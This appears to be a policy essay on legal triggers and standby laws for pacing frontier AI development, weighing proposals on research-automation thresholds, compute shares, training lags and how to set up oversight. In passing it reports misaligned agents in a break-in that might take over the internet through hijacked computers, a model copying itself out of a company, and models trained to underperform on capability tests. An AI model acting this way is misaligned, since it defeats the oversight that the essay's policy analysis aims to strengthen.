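The third row matters because a threshold marks an amount of progress, so it gives less warning when progress speeds up. A threshold that leaves officials a year at today's pace leaves them six months if the pace doubles. Slow reporting shortens the warning further. A company that reports every three months, as under California's law, could cross the threshold the day after filing, and officials would not find out until the next report, with only three of the six months left.

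Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that early policy actions on AI were at least a year behind the technology. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the July break-in, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He runs a company that sells these systems, and this is a guess about a worst case. But 18 months of preparation starting that September would end in March 2028, well after the period he was worried about.

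For sectoral rules, the illustration measures the time from when a tenth of firms in a field use AI for some sensitive task to when half do. The 55 months of preparation runs from the European Commission's request for technical standards in May 2023 to December 2027, when most high-risk duties are due to apply. Starting from scratch can therefore be too slow even in the slow version of the deployment-led account. Writing the standards early solves that problem, but is not enough if adoption is fast. In that case, a regulator would need a crude interim rule, such as requiring a person to review every rejected job application, while it finishes the detailed one.

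Late regulation does less harm when wide deployment leads the transformation, at least for most uses. A hiring regulator that arrives six months late can still order a company to fix its software and compensate applicants. If a laboratory loses control of a much more capable system, the damage may be impossible to repair. A government with money for only one standby law should therefore write it for the laboratories, even if it thinks deployment is more likely to lead the transformation.

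### Pacing as a worked case

The best-developed proposals for AI triggers concern pacing, or controlling how fast the most capable systems improve. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), at least 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that the world may need the option to buy time, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz emphasised in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the government to help prepare tools for later use and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

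The statement did not specify what pacing would involve. In IFP's conditional version, companies that pass a threshold would shift chips and staff from risky research to safety work, stronger public defences and wider use of existing AI. The American testing centre would first write guidelines with AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk when AI does AI research, specify how much human oversight such research needs, and include a plan for making the shift while keeping the companies commercially viable.

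On the research-led account, the plan would slow the most dangerous part of the loop and speed up the work that makes it safer. On the deployment-led account, the plan would probably go unused. If a company did pass the threshold, the freed chips would serve hospitals, offices and software firms, where most of AI's value lies on that account. IFP also hopes that concrete thresholds will help the two camps agree, since people who doubt that research automation can go so far expect the limits never to apply.

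IFP's plan still lacks some of the five parts of a trigger. Crossing a threshold would lead officials only to consider moving resources, and IFP's list of topics for the guidelines includes no rule for moving them back. IFP defends the exercise mainly as planning for "the day after" an explosion in capabilities. It fears that unprepared politicians would otherwise choose a cruder measure, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres.

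In August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four stricter options:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes
- a lag, so that companies could use a model for AI research only about nine months after its training ended
- a limit on the risk a company may create, as judged by outside assessors, of perhaps 1% a month for existential catastrophe.

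A policy for research-led transformation can go wrong if it forces deployment. Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of compute earns revenue from customers, and they still worried about a glut. A company required to offer 70% would have three and a half times as much to sell, perhaps with too few buyers. IFP's looser incentives don't set a required share.

AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt fast self-improvement should accept the lag, because in their view it would change little. It would change little for the wider economy, but not for the companies. Almost all the research Claude leads at Anthropic is work it took over between February and August 2026. If the lag had applied in August, Anthropic's researchers would have been working with models trained by the previous November, and most of that AI-led work would probably have disappeared. A company could therefore lose a useful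 tool even if fast self-improvement was not coming.

### Too weak for some, impossible for others

Companies have begun to pace themselves a little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI builds its own successors without people. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research on more capable models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

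Critics who want a full stop find this absurdly small. Amodei had earlier argued that a slowdown made sense because companies could use the time to study current models. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared that plan to slowing a car near a cliff in thick fog, when the driver should stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, now thinks the comparison was too generous, because 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks even over the six further generations of Claude that he imagines once self-improvement takes off. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, wants immediate limits on self-improvement and binding independent oversight, and warns governments not to give companies a liability shield in exchange.

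Sceptics on the other side think that no slowdown will happen, or that nobody needs one. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that he doubted Anthropic's call was genuine. He said Elon Musk would never slow down. That is a good objection to a voluntary pact, which fails if one leading company stays out. It is a weaker objection to a law, which would bind Musk's company too. But IFP warns that controls on American companies alone could put them behind Chinese ones, and an agreement with China would need verification technology that isn't ready.

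Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, describes the slowdown that he and other signatories have in mind as temporary, and says AI would still progress much faster than it does today. This partly answers the most common complaint about pacing, that it would deny people the benefits of AI. Someone who expects AI to keep progressing at roughly its present speed should expect to lose almost nothing under this slowdown. Stricter versions would deprive that person of real benefits, and their supporters should admit it.

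### False alarms and missed alarms

Dangerous accelerations are presumably rare, so even a fairly accurate trigger will raise many false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one begins in a given year, and that an indicator goes off in 80% of the years when one begins and 10% of the years when none does. When the indicator goes off, there is only a 47% chance that the danger is real.

Officials could wait for a second, independent indicator with the same accuracy. If both went off, the chance of a real acceleration would rise to 88%, but the pair would miss 36% of real cases instead of 20%. A better design would send in inspectors when either indicator went off, which is cheap and would catch 96% of real cases, and limit research only when both did. Real indicators are rarely independent, because many come from the same company's records, so the improvement would be smaller.

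Mengesha describes how, over time, false alarms damage officials' credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen. Triggers can also miss events that fit no category. Mengesha's example is a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how serious the situation is. In a survey cited by Bodkin and colleagues, one AI researcher complained that making a red line more concrete moves it further from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Officials therefore need some power to order an inspection even when no trigger has gone off.

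### When the company controls the indicator

If a government had adopted Sarma and colleagues' 50% threshold in August 2026, the 26% of research and development that Claude led at Anthropic would have fallen below it, but the more than 90% on which Claude at least collaborated would have been far above it. Depending on what "substantially automated" means, the threshold was either still months from being reached or already passed, and Anthropic would have chosen and applied the definition.

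A company would have more incentive to interpret the rule in its own favour as it neared the threshold. AI Futures Project also warns that a company might train its models to do badly on tests of research ability. It thinks auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on research tasks, to see what it can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

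Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, much as some banking regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this and has begun working with such evaluators. They would make a trigger much harder to game, but only if they report to someone other than the company. A law should therefore define the trigger, give the evaluators the underlying records, and let them tell the regulator directly when a threshold has been crossed. At least one indicator should also come from outside the company, such as Epoch AI's index of released models, even though it will lag behind.

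### Powers that never lapse

Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that officials given standby powers will start to see reasons to use them. Their safeguard is oversight by the elected branches. American emergency law shows how weak such oversight can be. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider ending each one every six months. Presidents renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than 45 years.

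That expiry date failed because the person who held the power could also extend it. A standby law for AI could give those two roles to different people. The law would not expire, so gridlock could not remove it, but each use would end after, say, 90 days unless someone other than the official using it confirmed that the indicator was still above the threshold. A longer extension would need a vote in the legislature.

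Ending a slowdown is also risky. A forum post, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, asks whether companies would keep stockpiling chips during one. If they did, lifting all the limits at once could cause a larger burst of progress than the one that set off the trigger. Officials could instead lift the limits in steps and check the indicator after each one.
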